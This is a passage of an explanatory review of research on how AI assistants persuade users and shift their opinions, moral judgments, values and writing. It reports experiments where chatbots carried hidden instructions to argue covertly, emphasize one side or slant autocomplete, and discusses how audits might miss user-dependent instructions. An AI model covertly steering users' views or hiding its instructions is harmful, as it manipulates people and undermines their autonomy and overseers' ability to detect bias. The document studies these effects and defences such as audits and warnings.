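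A company can make its model more persuasive without making it larger. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved opinions 3.5 points more than the August 2024 version, although both are probably the same size. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that training a model with a hundred times as much computing power would add only 3.2 points. They also trained a separate model to predict which reply would be most persuasive. With its help, a small model that anyone can download became as persuasive as the older GPT-4o.

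### What happens to accuracy

Hackenburg and colleagues had a model with web search check more than 466,000 of the chatbots' claims, and it rated 81% of them accurate. They compared a sample of its ratings with those of professional fact-checkers. However, the changes that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. The share of accurate claims was 12.5 percentage points lower for the newer version of GPT-4o than for the older one. When the researchers told the newer version to use facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. They estimated that a chatbot combining the most persuasive features they tested would move opinions by 15.9 points and make about 22 checkable claims per conversation, 30% of which would be wrong.

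The false claims don't seem to be what persuades people. When the researchers told one model to make things up, its accuracy fell but it became no more persuasive. The false claims may appear because a model told to keep producing evidence runs out of good evidence. Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai, who wrote a commentary on the election experiments, warn that AI persuasion can spread "uneven inaccuracies even under explicit instructions to remain truthful", because models' knowledge varies by subject (quoted in Nature Asia, 2025).

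Chatbots can also spread false beliefs when they argue for them. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), 3,996 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a model that argued either for it or against it. Arguing for the theory raised belief in it substantially, and arguing against it lowered belief. People who heard the case for the conspiracy rated the model as more informative and trusted AI more afterwards than those who heard the case against it.

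A later correction reversed the effect, and telling the chatbot to give only accurate information greatly weakened its case for the conspiracy. GPT-5.2 almost entirely refused to make that case. Costello and colleagues also asked participants to write mock social media posts. The posts improved greatly after participants heard the case against a conspiracy, but changed little after they heard the case for it. If real posts follow the same pattern, a chatbot's corrections would spread more easily than its falsehoods. Telling a chatbot to be accurate helps much less with questions of value, since both replies to the woman with the job offer could be entirely true.

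### Eight weeks of ordinary use

Researchers arranged all of these participants' conversations. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, suggests that turning an ability to persuade into influence on the world may be harder, and Tadepalli finds no evidence of comparable persuasion outside studies. Velez and colleagues tested how large the difference is.

The researchers built a chatbot service with web search and voice features, and emailed nearly five million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. After about a month of getting used to the service, 3,160 of these voters entered the experiment in August 2026. For the next eight weeks, the researchers paid participants for each week they held at least ten conversations, and they could talk about whatever they liked.

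The experiment was about universal basic income, a regular cash payment to everyone without conditions. American politicians rarely discuss it, so opinions should have been easy to move, and the subject fits naturally into conversations about jobs, money or automation. For 1,422 people, the researchers secretly instructed the assistant, through its system prompt, to argue against the user's existing position. It was to do so at most once per conversation, in a sentence or two, and only where the subject fitted. The other 1,738 people used the same assistant without the instruction. The researchers assigned 632 of them to have one openly persuasive conversation about basic income, again against their own position, as part of the final survey. Of these, 514 took the survey.

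The table gives the effects on people's attitudes to basic income. Its last two rows come from a separate experiment with the two models that ran the service.

| What people received | Shift towards the side argued (standard deviations) |
|---|---|
| Eight weeks with the hidden instruction | 0.034 |
| The same, counting only people who heard the argument | About 0.07 |
| One open conversation at the end of the study | 0.36 |
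| One open conversation with DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.56 |
| One open conversation with Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.82 |

If the policy had been on a ballot, the hidden instruction would have changed the vote by about 1 percentage point and the open conversation by 21. The 95% confidence interval for the 0.034 estimate runs from almost exactly zero to 0.069, so the true effect could be negligible or twice as large, but either would be far below 0.36.

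The gap exists partly because many people never saw the message. After five weeks, the assistant had mentioned basic income to only a third of the group. The researchers then added an economics story and some suggested questions to everyone's home screen, which raised the figure to 60% by the end of the study. The subject came up in only about 3.4% of the group's conversations.

The other reason is that the message had little effect on the people it reached. Some mentions were hedged or neutral, so the share of people who heard the assistant argue its assigned side was closer to half. Dividing 0.034 by that share gives an average effect of about 0.07 on the people who heard the argument, assuming that the instruction didn't affect anyone else. Limited reach therefore accounts for a factor of about two in the tenfold gap, and the message's weak effect accounts for a factor of about five.

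The message was weak partly because it was short. In a typical conversation, the sentences that named basic income came to about 54 words with the hidden instruction, compared with 212 with the open one. Repetition didn't seem to help. The researchers used conversations from before the experiment to predict who would give the assistant the most openings to make the argument. The top third heard it 2.4 times as often as the bottom third but were no more persuaded.

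The effect also did not build up over time. Estimates from seven weekly survey questions about basic income ranged from −0.020 to 0.023 standard deviations, and none was distinguishable from zero. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because for the first five weeks most of the group had heard nothing that could build up. The effect may also have been brief. It was 0.099 standard deviations among people whose conversations had offered an opening in the 24 hours before the final survey, and 0.059 among those with an opening in the previous seven days. These people weren't randomly selected, so the comparison is only suggestive.

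### When users raise the subject themselves

An earlier test on the same service is closer to the job offer example. In July 2026, Velez and colleagues asked participants to discuss social media with the assistant. It emphasized the mental health benefits to a randomly chosen half, without volunteering any harms, and gave the others a balanced account. The assistant did not disclose its instructions to either group.

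The one-sided version moved attitudes by 0.17 standard deviations, five times as much as eight weeks of asides about basic income. The effect was 0.10 three weeks later, and by nine weeks it was 0.03 and no longer distinguishable from zero. The effect on one belief lasted longer than most. Eight weeks after the researchers removed the instruction, people who had received the one-sided version were still less likely to think that scientists agree social media harms mental health. The researchers had not registered this test in advance, and they had told people what to discuss. But the result suggests that selective emphasis can shift attitudes on a subject the user asks about, even if nobody announces an attempt to persuade.

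### The cost to the company

Although the hidden instruction was restrained, people whose assistant had it were slightly more likely than the control group to say that the service felt biased (by 0.12 standard deviations) and that it was trying to persuade them (by 0.13). They were also less willing to recommend it or keep using it (by 0.11 in each case).

The loss of goodwill affected what people said they would do, but they still trusted the service about as much as other participants did and sent about as many messages. They could not easily leave without giving up their weekly payment, so the experiment may understate how many customers a company would lose.

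A company whose assistant argued more forcefully would be much easier to catch. People rated the open conversation 1.28 standard deviations higher for bias and 1.55 higher for apparent intent to persuade than a conversation about autumn. Velez and colleagues conclude that persuasion that is both effective and undetected may be hard to achieve through a chatbot's instructions alone.

### How often users raise politics

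Few conversations with assistants are about politics, which limits opportunities to persuade. On Velez and colleagues' service, 0.04% of conversations mentioned abortion, 0.3% immigration and 0.7% the war in Iran. About 0.7% concerned the 2026 midterm elections, which were weeks away when the study ended. Economic problems came up in 1.8% and everyday questions of money and work in 4.5%, even though the researchers had been encouraging economic topics.

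Conversations with Claude show a similar pattern. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic's analysis of 250,000 American conversations from the last week of September 2026. About 0.51% were about elections or voting, and only about 0.01% were requests for a voting recommendation. Most people who are offered a political conversation seem to turn it down. According to the 虎嗅网 commentary, only 73 of 8,000 people were willing to talk politics with an AI.

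In the broader category in Anthropic's data, about 5.75% of conversations touched on politics, public policy or social issues. At that rate, someone who has ten conversations a week would have about 30 of these in a year. The number probably varies widely between users, because the people who raise politics tend to be the most engaged in it. Their opinions are also usually the hardest to change. All these figures leave out conversations about family, work and money, in which an assistant can express values without mentioning politics.

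### A tilt across many topics

The field experiment is good evidence that a company could not move opinion very far on one chosen policy by adding a discreet instruction to its assistant. It is much weaker evidence about whether default values spread, because it tested a different kind of influence.

The assistant argued against each user's own side. Its instructions were to oppose basic income with 903 people and support it with 519. If everyone had responded equally, supporters and opponents would have moved slightly towards each other. Default values, by contrast, push everyone the same way, including people who already agree. In the experiments before the American election, people who already agreed with the chatbot hardly moved, while those who disagreed did. A push in one direction could therefore shift the average opinion and narrow the range of opinion, mainly by moving people who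 disagreed.

The experiment also covered only one issue. Suppose a tilt moved people by 0.034 standard deviations on each of ten issues, and that opinions on any two of them had a correlation of 0.2. Averaging each person's ten answers would reduce the differences between people but not the tilt, so people's overall outlook would shift by about 0.064 standard deviations. That is still small, but it is nearly twice what a study of a single issue would find.

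The remark about basic income was also added to a reply about something else, whereas default values influence which considerations appear in the reply the user asked for, as in the social media test. Eight weeks is short compared with years of use, and nobody knows whether small effects would accumulate or keep fading. The researchers cancelled a second survey, planned for four weeks after the first, because the initial effect was so small.

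Velez and colleagues acknowledge that the effect could be smaller or larger in other settings. They expect smaller effects on more polarized issues or in a prominent election, and their payments and suggested questions probably created more openings for persuasion than ordinary use would. But a determined company could have a larger effect by training its model to be persuasive instead of relying on a system prompt, or by having it draw on biased sources. Participants had used the service for only about four weeks before the experiment, and they knew they were in a study and might encounter persuasive information. They were also more Democratic and more politically engaged than voters overall. Velez and colleagues note that even an effect this small could matter in a close election.

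### Audits as a defence

Covert persuasion has to appear in an assistant's answers, so outsiders can look for it. Velez and colleagues suggest that independent auditors send the same questions repeatedly and check whether the answers become more political. They did not try this on their own assistant, but their figures give an idea of how it might work. If the assistant raised basic income in 3.4% of conversations, an auditor who held 100 conversations like those of ordinary users would have about a 97% chance of seeing it at least once. Recognizing the remark as part of a campaign would be harder. A broader political tilt would affect more answers, giving auditors more chances to detect it.

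An audit could still miss instructions that depend on the user. If half the remarks in an auditor's sample favoured basic income and half opposed it, the average would look balanced. To detect such instructions, auditors would need accounts with different political histories, as in the audit that found GPT agreeing with whoever asked about abortion.

Auditors who look for changes in an assistant's answers won't see a lean that was there from the start. To find one, they need to compare the answers with something else, such as the views of a population or the answers the assistant gives to users who lean the other way. The audits of default values used comparisons like these and found consistent leans. But an audit protects users only if a company corrects the problems found or users learn about them.

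### Warning people in advance

A short warning can help users resist persuasion. Orchinik and Rand (2026) tested one on 3,208 Americans in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*. Before talking with a chatbot that would argue against their views, some participants read that language models can sound confident without being accurate or balanced, can be prompted to persuade, and may emphasize one side of an issue. Participants discussed housing policy with GPT-4.1 in the first experiment and one of 15 political questions with Grok 4.5 in the second.

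The warnings reduced the change in opinion by about 48%. Telling people which side the chatbot would argue made no significant difference beyond the general warning. Trust in AI fell by less than one point out of 100, which could be due to chance, so the warning doesn't seem to work by making people distrust AI altogether. DiGiuseppe and Robison found that people also discounted ChatGPT's arguments after reading that it was biased against their party, but Orchinik and Rand's warning worked without any claim that the chatbot favoured anyone.

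Without a warning, opinions moved by an average of about 8 points out of 100. The warnings halved this movement when the researchers pooled the results as percentages, but reduced it by only about 2 points when they pooled the results in points. The figures differ because the two calculations give different weight to issues on which people moved a lot or a little. Some of the 8 points may not have been persuasion. The chatbot nearly always argued against the participant's first answer, and people who give an extreme answer once tend to give a milder one the next time, whatever happens in between.

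The warning also came immediately before a conversation in which the chatbot openly argued a case. Orchinik and Rand did not test whether people remember the warning weeks later, when asking a chatbot about something that doesn't seem political. They also do not know whether it would make people resist accurate corrections, such as those that reduce belief in conspiracy theories. They suggest that future lessons should help people tell good information from bad instead of making them more sceptical of everything.

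## Can an assistant change moral judgments and values as well as opinions?

Moral judgments are closer to values than policy opinions are, and at least one experiment has measured value priorities directly. The chatbots varied a lot in how directive they were. Some had instructions to change people's judgments, others suggested wording that favoured one side, and others had instructions to recommend nothing, which is the closest match to the job offer example.

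### Chatbots that argue for a moral verdict

In an early study, *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023) asked ChatGPT whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five. Its answers were sometimes for the sacrifice and sometimes against it. They then showed Americans one of these answers and asked them to judge a runaway trolley dilemma. In one version, diverting the trolley would kill one person instead of five. In the other, the only way to stop the trolley was to push a large stranger off a bridge.

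Participants tended to agree with the answer they had read, and it made little difference whether the researchers attributed it to ChatGPT or to a "moral advisor". Most participants sided with the advice on whether to push the stranger, whichever answer it gave. Afterwards, 80% of participants said they would have judged the same way without the advice. But the judgments they thought they would have made also leaned towards it.

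The analysis covers only 767 of the 1,851 people recruited, because the researchers had decided in advance to exclude anyone who couldn't identify both the adviser and the advice. People who remember advice may also be those it influenced, so the effect on the whole group was probably smaller. Ikeda (2024), in *Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas*, later found that ChatGPT's advice affected decisions about as much as an expert's did. Some decisions did not change, particularly those based on negative emotions.

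Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, tested whether such changes last. Their final sample was 53 people, recruited through the University of Hong Kong, with an average age of about 23. Participants rated how immoral eight acts were, from 1 (not at all) to 9 (extremely). The acts included a manager promoting a relative who performs badly and a teacher hitting a sleeping pupil's hand with a ruler. After rating each act, participants talked to a chatbot for five minutes and then rated the act again. The chatbot had secret instructions to shift the rating for four of the acts, and for the other four it chatted about something unrelated, such as whether dogs are better than cats. About two weeks later, 47 of the participants rated all the acts again.

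| What the chatbot did | Average rating before | Right after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argued for a stricter judgment (26 people) | 3.2 | 4.4 | 4.7 |
| Argued for a more lenient judgment (47 people) | 7.5 | 7.0 | 6.8 |
| Talked about something else (47 people) | 5.6 | 5.5 | 5.4 |

Teng and colleagues say the effect grew stronger over the two weeks, but the later changes were well within what chance could produce. They also report very large standardized effects, up to about 2 standard deviations, which are hard to compare with other studies because sorting ratings into high and low groups leaves little variation within each group. The ratings themselves shifted by about half a point towards leniency and a little over one point towards strictness.

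### Would the ratings have moved anyway?

The chatbot argued for leniency when a person's first rating was above 5, for strictness when it was below 5, and for a randomly chosen side when it was exactly 5. As in Orchinik and Rand's experiments, some of the change may therefore be regression to the mean, the tendency of extreme first answers to be followed by less extreme ones even without persuasion. The stable average in the table's last row doesn't rule this out, because high ratings that drifted down and low ratings that drifted up would cancel out.

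Teng and colleagues answer this objection by splitting the comparison ratings into those above and below 5. Right after the conversation, neither group had changed significantly, but the ratings the chatbot had argued about had moved. Regression therefore probably doesn't explain the immediate effect, although the result for leniency was only just statistically significant.

The evidence that the effect lasted is weaker. By the two-week follow-up, the high comparison ratings had fallen too. The researchers conclude that the persuasion lasted because the ratings the chatbot had lowered stayed about the same over those two weeks. But if the comparison ratings were falling toward them, the chatbot's effect was shrinking. Regression to the mean may have appeared late because people still remembered their first rating after five minutes but had forgotten it after two weeks.

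Discussing an act might also moderate people's ratings, whichever way the chatbot argues. The unrelated conversations can't rule this out, because they didn't cover the acts. Randomly choosing which way the chatbot argued about each act would have addressed both problems.

Participants also rated how much punishment each wrongdoer deserved, and these ratings barely changed. The chatbot had a small overall effect at first, but it was gone two weeks later. Punishment ratings did not change significantly at either point when the chatbot argued for leniency, and were significantly higher only at the follow-up when it argued for strictness. The researchers suggest that the effect was weak because the chatbot's instructions mentioned only immorality. But someone whose values had changed would probably also want a different punishment, so the chatbot seems to have changed participants' judgments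 of particular acts more than their values.

### Two chatbots with different moral theories

In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned participants to one of two versions of a GPT-4o chatbot. One reasoned from moral rules, and the other from whatever would produce the best overall outcome. Regression to the mean would affect both groups equally, so it can't explain a difference between them. Participants judged 20 moral dilemmas, discussed all 20 with the chatbot a week later, and judged them again on their own two weeks after that. About a fifth of the original 160 participants dropped out, leaving a final sample of 124.

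The researchers measured concern for rules and concern for outcomes separately. In half of the dilemmas, harming someone produces a better overall result, and in the other half it does not. The method assumes that concern for outcomes determines an answer with probability U. When it doesn't, concern for rules does so with probability D. Concern for outcomes leads people to reject only the harms without a greater benefit, while concern for rules leads them to reject every harm. So

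share of harms rejected when there is no greater benefit = U + (1−U)·D

share of harms rejected when there is a greater benefit = (1−U)·D

For example, someone who rejects 90% of the harms that bring no greater benefit and 60% of the harms that do has a U of 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3 and a D of 0.6/(1 − 0.3), or about 0.86.

Right after the discussions, people who had talked to the rule-based chatbot scored 0.90 standard deviations higher on concern for rules than the other group. People who had talked to the outcome-based chatbot scored 0.98 standard deviations higher on concern for outcomes. Two weeks later, the differences were 0.53 and 0.73. Lyu and colleagues call the decay slight, but the difference in concern for rules shrank by about two-fifths. Still, this is much better evidence of a lasting effect than the Hong Kong experiment.

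The lasting effect may have been narrower than a change in moral outlook, because people judged the same 20 dilemmas each time and may have remembered the conclusions they had reached with the chatbot. Each person also exchanged about 49 messages with a chatbot that, unlike ordinary assistants, always argued from the same moral theory.

A second experiment tested whether the influence extended to subjects the chatbots hadn't discussed. The researchers randomly assigned 274 Americans to three groups. One discussed the dilemmas with the rule-based chatbot, one discussed them with the outcome-based chatbot, and one judged them without a chatbot. Everyone then rated 11 proposed policies, including mandatory vaccination, abortion rights and compulsory organ donation. The rule-based chatbot increased concern for rules, and people more concerned with rules were less willing to vote for each of the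 policies. The outcome-based chatbot increased concern for outcomes, but that concern was not consistently linked to support for the policies.

Lyu and colleagues conclude that a chatbot could change political opinions without discussing politics. However, they randomized the chatbot but not people's concern for moral rules. People who care a lot about such rules may oppose abortion for other reasons, such as religion, which would make the estimated effect on policy views too large.

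### Writing aids that favour one side

An assistant can also take a side while it helps someone write. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post about whether social media is good for society. One group wrote alone. The others saw suggestions from GPT-3 for continuing their sentences, and hidden instructions made these suggestions either favour or criticize social media.

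People who received suggestions were about twice as likely as those who wrote alone to argue in their posts for the view those suggestions favoured. In a survey afterwards, 45% of those whose model favoured social media agreed that it is good for society, compared with 35% of those who had written alone. Opinions shifted by about 0.2 standard deviations in each direction. Laziness doesn't explain this well, since people wrote 63% of their sentences without accepting any suggested words. Even when the suggestions contradicted their own view, only 30% of people said the suggestions were unbalanced.

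Sterling Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues followed this up in 2026 with two experiments on 2,582 people, 1,485 of whom wrote about standardized testing in schools (Dolan, 2026, *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*). GPT-3.5 generated suggestions of about 24 words that favoured testing. People who saw them ended up nearly half a point more favourable to testing, on a five-point scale, than people who wrote alone. Another group read the model's arguments as a list before writing and moved less, so the information alone can't explain the whole effect.

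Attitudes also shifted among the roughly 30% of people who didn't accept a single suggestion, which suggests that seeing the words on the screen was enough to shift them. But these people chose not to accept any suggestions, so they may have differed from the rest in other ways.

In the second experiment, 1,097 people wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for people convicted of serious crimes, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The researchers had measured their opinions weeks earlier. The opinions of people who wrote with the slanted suggestions shifted towards the position the suggestions favoured, while those of the comparison group did not shift. In an example from Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, a participant began with "In my view", and the model suggested text that called for the death penalty to be illegal and cited the Eighth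 Amendment, which bans cruel and unusual punishment. About three-quarters of the people who received suggestions called them reasonable and balanced.

The researchers told some participants about the bias before they wrote and others straight afterwards. "Nothing helped," Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, says in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write*. In Orchinik and Rand's experiments, by contrast, a short warning halved the effect of a chatbot that argued openly. Perhaps people find it harder to discount a view they have just expressed in their own essay than an argument from someone else. Williams-Ceci suggests that participants may have inferred their opinions from what they wrote, adjusted their opinions to match it, or had the model's arguments fresh in mind. The experiments were not designed to separate these explanations.

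People ask assistants for help with writing far more often than for moral guidance, so even a weak effect from writing help could reach many people. However, the researchers deliberately slanted the models, measured only attitudes to particular issues, and didn't test how long the effect lasted.

A chatbot can also slant a discussion by appealing to particular values. In *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios*, Wise, Zhou and colleagues (2025) had 336 people decide whether to change US defence spending while talking to a neutral chatbot or one that framed the question around certain values. The value-framed chatbots changed people's budget choices relative to the neutral one. But some people whose values conflicted with the framing became more attached to their original preference. If that reaction is common, an assistant that consistently favours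 certain values could move some users further from them.

### A thinking partner that recommends nothing

In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) tested whether a conversation can change value priorities when the assistant isn't instructed to take a side. In each of three rounds, 200 American adults read a dilemma from Reddit, wrote advice for the person facing it and answered a questionnaire about their own values. One dilemma was almost the same as the job offer example. The others set a young man's plans against his family's wishes or needs.

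The assistant appeared only in the second round, when 150 people discussed the dilemma with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. The researchers instructed each model to act as a "thinking partner" that helps people reason without recommending anything or promoting any value. Every conversation opened with the same question about the main things to consider. People could move on after five messages or ten minutes.

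The remaining 50 people used the same screen to read a fixed AI-written text of about 350 words, which restated considerations already in the dilemma. They could not reply to the text. They then wrote advice and answered the questionnaire like everyone else. The comparison therefore accounts for the effects of reading AI-written text, giving advice and answering questions about values.

The questionnaire was a version of Schwartz's, with ratings from 1 to 6. Each round used a different 19 of its 57 descriptions of people, so nobody saw the same one twice. In an earlier test on 100 people, the three sets gave similar results. The main score, called personal focus, is the average rating of seven descriptions of openness or self-enhancement minus the average of ten descriptions of conservation or self-transcendence. It rises when people give more weight to their own independence and success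 relative to security, tradition and care for others.

After the conversations, personal focus had risen more than in the group that read the fixed text, by 0.51 standard deviations for ChatGPT, 0.46 for Claude and 0.37 for Gemini. Nearly all of this difference came from self-enhancement (achievement and power). People's unadjusted ratings for self-transcendence (concern for others) barely fell, but those values became relatively less important as ratings for achievement and power rose.

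By the next round, the groups no longer differed detectably from people who had read the fixed text. Rahman and colleagues found no sign that people's value priorities had become more similar, even though the averages had moved in the same direction.

### Did the assistants pass on their own values?

Rahman and colleagues think the common direction most likely arises because all three models lean towards the values of Western, individualist societies. The audits of default values do show such a lean. But in Huang and colleagues' study, models that filled in a values questionnaire ranked achievement and power low and benevolence near the top. If people had simply absorbed the values that models report, self-enhancement should have fallen.

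The models may emphasize values in conversation that differ from those they report in a questionnaire. The researchers analysed how closely people's advice resembled the replies they had received, but not which values those replies emphasized, so we can't tell from the experiment whether the models do this.

Part of the effect might not depend on what the assistants wrote. People who talked to an assistant spent a median of 3.7 minutes longer on the second round than those who read the fixed text, and had to put their thoughts into words. Thinking longer about a dilemma like the job offer might draw people's attention to what the person in it could gain. To test this, researchers would need another group that spent the same time writing about the dilemma or discussing it with a person.

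Rahman and colleagues asked people about their trust in the assistant, its likeability and intelligence, and the quality of its replies. None of these ratings reliably predicted how far people's values moved. Landes and colleagues' experiments on moral advice also suggested that an assistant can influence people even if it has little prestige.

### What "temporary" means here

The whole session took about 29 minutes, so the effect had disappeared within minutes. This is strong evidence that a single conversation of this kind does not greatly change people's general priorities.

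The effect disappeared partly because the comparison group also changed. Scores in the three conversation groups fell by 0.20 to 0.27 points after the second round, while the comparison group's score rose by 0.11, which accounts for roughly a third of the narrowing of the gap. With only 50 people in each group, the study could not reliably detect differences smaller than about 0.37 points. That is close to the size of the original effect, so the study could have missed a smaller remaining effect.

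The dilemma also changed between rounds, so people discussed one with the assistant and read another before answering the final questionnaire. The shift might have faded with time, or it might have been tied to the first dilemma and returned if they had thought about it again. The second possibility could help explain why Lyu and colleagues found effects after two weeks, since their participants went back to the dilemmas they had discussed. A conclusion about a particular case may last longer than a change in general priorities.

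A temporary shift could still matter if someone makes a decision before it fades. The woman with the job offer might accept it an hour after asking an assistant, and her priorities might return to normal only after she had moved to the new city. Rahman and colleagues argue that the values on a person's mind during a decision are especially good predictors of what they choose. However, they did not score which option participants recommended, so their experiment doesn't show that the shift changed anyone's advice. Participants also considered other people's dilemmas, and a user with something at stake might be more or less easily influenced.

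### Could temporary shifts add up?

People who use assistants regularly may have many such conversations, and whether the shifts accumulate depends on how much of each survives until the next. Suppose every conversation raises personal focus by 0.4 standard deviations, and a fraction k of any shift remains when the next one begins. After many conversations, the amount left over just before each new one settles at

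0.4 × k/(1−k)

If 10% survives, the leftover shift settles at about 0.04, which would hardly matter. If half survives, it reaches 0.4, and if 80% survives, it reaches 1.6, which would be enormous. These figures are illustrative, and the larger ones are probably too high because they assume that people whose views have already shifted keep shifting by the same amount. In the eight-week field experiment on basic income, people who heard the argument more often were no more persuaded.

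Some deliberate attempts to change people's values have had lasting effects. Rahman and colleagues cite a review of 25 experiments, which found small to medium effects on value priorities. The review, *Changing Personal Values through Value-Manipulation Tasks* (Russo, Danioni and colleagues, 2022), describes values as relatively stable but not immutable. In one experiment that Rahman and colleagues mention, the effects of a 30-minute exercise meant to strengthen benevolence were still detectable four weeks later. But unlike the thinking partners, such exercises typically tell people which value to think about.

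*Changes in value priorities due to the COVID-19 pandemic* summarizes a proposal by psychologists Anat Bardi and Robin Goodwin that values can change in two ways. In the effortful way, people consciously reconsider what matters to them. In the automatic way, something in their surroundings brings a value to mind without deliberate reflection. An assistant that kept mentioning career prospects could repeatedly provide such a cue, while one that asked a user to justify her priorities might prompt effortful change. Rahman and colleagues' result is consistent with a brief automatic effect, but a lasting change would need something to reinforce it.

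Lasting changes in adults' values are usually slow. *Value incoherence precedes value change* reports that events such as immigration or a terrorist attack can change adults' values, but that the changes may be short-lived and reversible. *Individual and generational value change in an adult population* lists other possible causes, including economic crises, physical decline, marriage and parenthood. Most of these alter a person's circumstances for years, so daily life keeps reinforcing the new priorities. A conversation doesn't do that by itself, though it could lead to a decision that does. If an assistant's emphasis on achievement led the woman to move, her new job might change her values more than the assistant did.

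Some values are also easier to change than others. *A Fundamental Difference in the Nature of Personal Values and Personality Traits* found that a value is much more stable when a person considers it highly important. So if family matters most to the woman, an assistant could probably more easily change how much she cares about novelty or status.

People may also respond most to influences that fit the values they already have. *Are values stable throughout adulthood?* describes a study that measured the values of English police trainees before their training and nine months after it. People who already considered certain values important seemed more likely to develop them further than people with opposing values. If assistants affect people the same way, repeated use could reinforce an assistant's leanings in users who already share them but have little effect on other users, which would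 increase the differences between the two groups.

Researchers would need to follow people for much longer to learn whether assistants change their values. Teng and colleagues and Lyu and colleagues followed participants for only about two weeks after the conversations. It is uncertain how much adults' values normally change, because few studies have tracked the same adults for long. *Age and gender differences in the value development of Dutch adults* reports that most such studies cover between three months and three years. A study of assistants would therefore need a randomized comparison group to separate their influence from ordinary changes over the same period.

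It should also include young people. *Value incoherence precedes value change* reports that values change more readily in childhood and adolescence, and more slowly as people approach adulthood. The participants in each of the experiments on moral judgments and values described here were all or mostly adults. A teenager who asks an assistant about friends, family and ambitions may have fewer settled priorities to counter its influence.

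## Do people who use the same assistants become more alike?

People become more alike only if the gaps between their views shrink, so a shift in the same direction isn't enough. Suppose each conversation closes a fraction p of the distance between a user's view and one fixed position. Users farther from that position move more, so the spread of views (the standard deviation) shrinks to 1−p of its previous size with each round of conversations. If p is 0.02 and users have one such conversation a week, 35% of the original spread remains after 52 weeks. This figure and the calculations that follow are illustrations, because nobody has measured p for values.

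Assistants may also adapt their answers to the user. Let k be how far apart an assistant's answers are for two users whose own views are one point apart. Each conversation then multiplies the spread by

1 − p(1−k)

| How the assistant responds | k | Spread left after a year (p = 0.02) |
|---|---|---|
| Gives everyone the same answer | 0 | 35% |
| Goes halfway to meet each user | 0.5 | 59% |
| Repeats each user's own view | 1 | 100% |
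| Exaggerates each user's view | 1.5 | 168% |

An assistant can therefore largely agree with its users and still make them more alike, as long as its answers vary less than their views do. But the calculation assumes that people move towards whatever they hear. Someone whose assistant partly agrees with her might instead become surer of her view, and users' views could then grow further apart.

Users may also drift back toward their original views between conversations. If they move a tenth of the way back each week, the spread in the table's first row stops falling at about 85% of its original size. Some drift is likely, since most of the measured effects on opinions and values faded at least partly within weeks.

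Users can become more alike while society becomes more divided. Suppose people's views on a scale from 0 to 10 have an average of 5 and a standard deviation of 2, and half of them spend a year with an assistant that always recommends 10. The standard deviation among users falls to 0.7. But users have also moved away from non-users, so the standard deviation across the whole population rises to about 2.2.

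### Writing and speech

The clearest evidence of convergence is in how people write. *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues, 2025) analysed the complexity of more than 880,000 texts, most of them Reddit stories, local news articles and computer science abstracts published since 2018. Complexity varied less in all three collections after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. ChatGPT may not have been the only cause, since the abstracts were already becoming more uniform. In the news articles, the amount of AI-written text did not reliably predict later falls in variety.

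The researchers also ran an experiment in which they asked GPT-3.5, Gemini Pro and Llama 3 to polish 2,000 Reddit posts and abstracts from before ChatGPT's release. They report that rewriting reduced the variance in the texts' complexity by 21% to 50%, which is a fall of about 11% to 29% in the standard deviation. However, the variance of the abstracts seemed to rise when Llama 3 corrected their grammar. By an automated measure, the texts kept almost all their meaning.

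Rewriting also made it harder for software to infer an author's characteristics. On a measure of accuracy where guessing would score 0.49, the score for predicting political affiliation fell from 0.66 to 0.59. The errors were mostly systematic. The software more often classified Republicans as Democrats, and it classified authors in general as older and more concerned with morality than they were.

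None of these writers had changed their minds. But people learn what others think partly by reading what they write. If editing hides the differences between writers, readers may see more agreement than there is, and those who follow the majority would be influenced partly by the editing.

AI writing suggestions can also make people from different countries write more alike. Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024), in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, asked 60 Indians and 58 Americans to write in English about a favourite food, public figure and festival, and to email their boss asking for two weeks' leave. Participants were randomly assigned to write alone or with suggestions from GPT-4o. Indians who had suggestions wrote more like Americans and described their own food and festivals much as a Western outsider might.

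The researchers chose the email to bring out values, which they regard as the deepest layer of a culture. However, they compared what people wrote, and some of the words came from GPT-4o, so the comparison doesn't show that the writers' own preferences changed.

Speech is a better test than writing of what people absorb, because nobody can paste text into an unscripted conversation. For *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024) searched about 825,000 unscripted podcast episodes for words that ChatGPT favours. They estimated how common each word would have been without ChatGPT by tracking words that it neither favours nor avoids. In science and technology podcasts, "delve" was about 44% more common than expected between 13 and 18 months after ChatGPT's release.

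An experiment with 496 people showed one way assistants could make their users more alike. Participants played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot secretly instructed to prefer certain words, such as "mug" over "cup". When they later described new pictures without the chatbot, they used its preferred word 58% of the time and the alternative 23% of the time. Only 3% had noticed anything unusual about its vocabulary.

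By the final months of the data, the use of "delve" in podcasts had fallen below the expected level, although "boast", "meticulous" and "showcase" remained popular. Yakura and colleagues suggest that speakers avoided "delve" once it became known as a sign of AI writing, and OpenAI's newer models also used it less. People might also resist a value they associated with chatbots, but a value is much harder to spot than an odd word.

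The podcasts are also better evidence that people's speech shifted in one direction than that it converged. Words that ChatGPT avoids did not become rarer, and people who add the same word to their vocabulary don't necessarily sound more alike.

### Does similar writing mean similar values?

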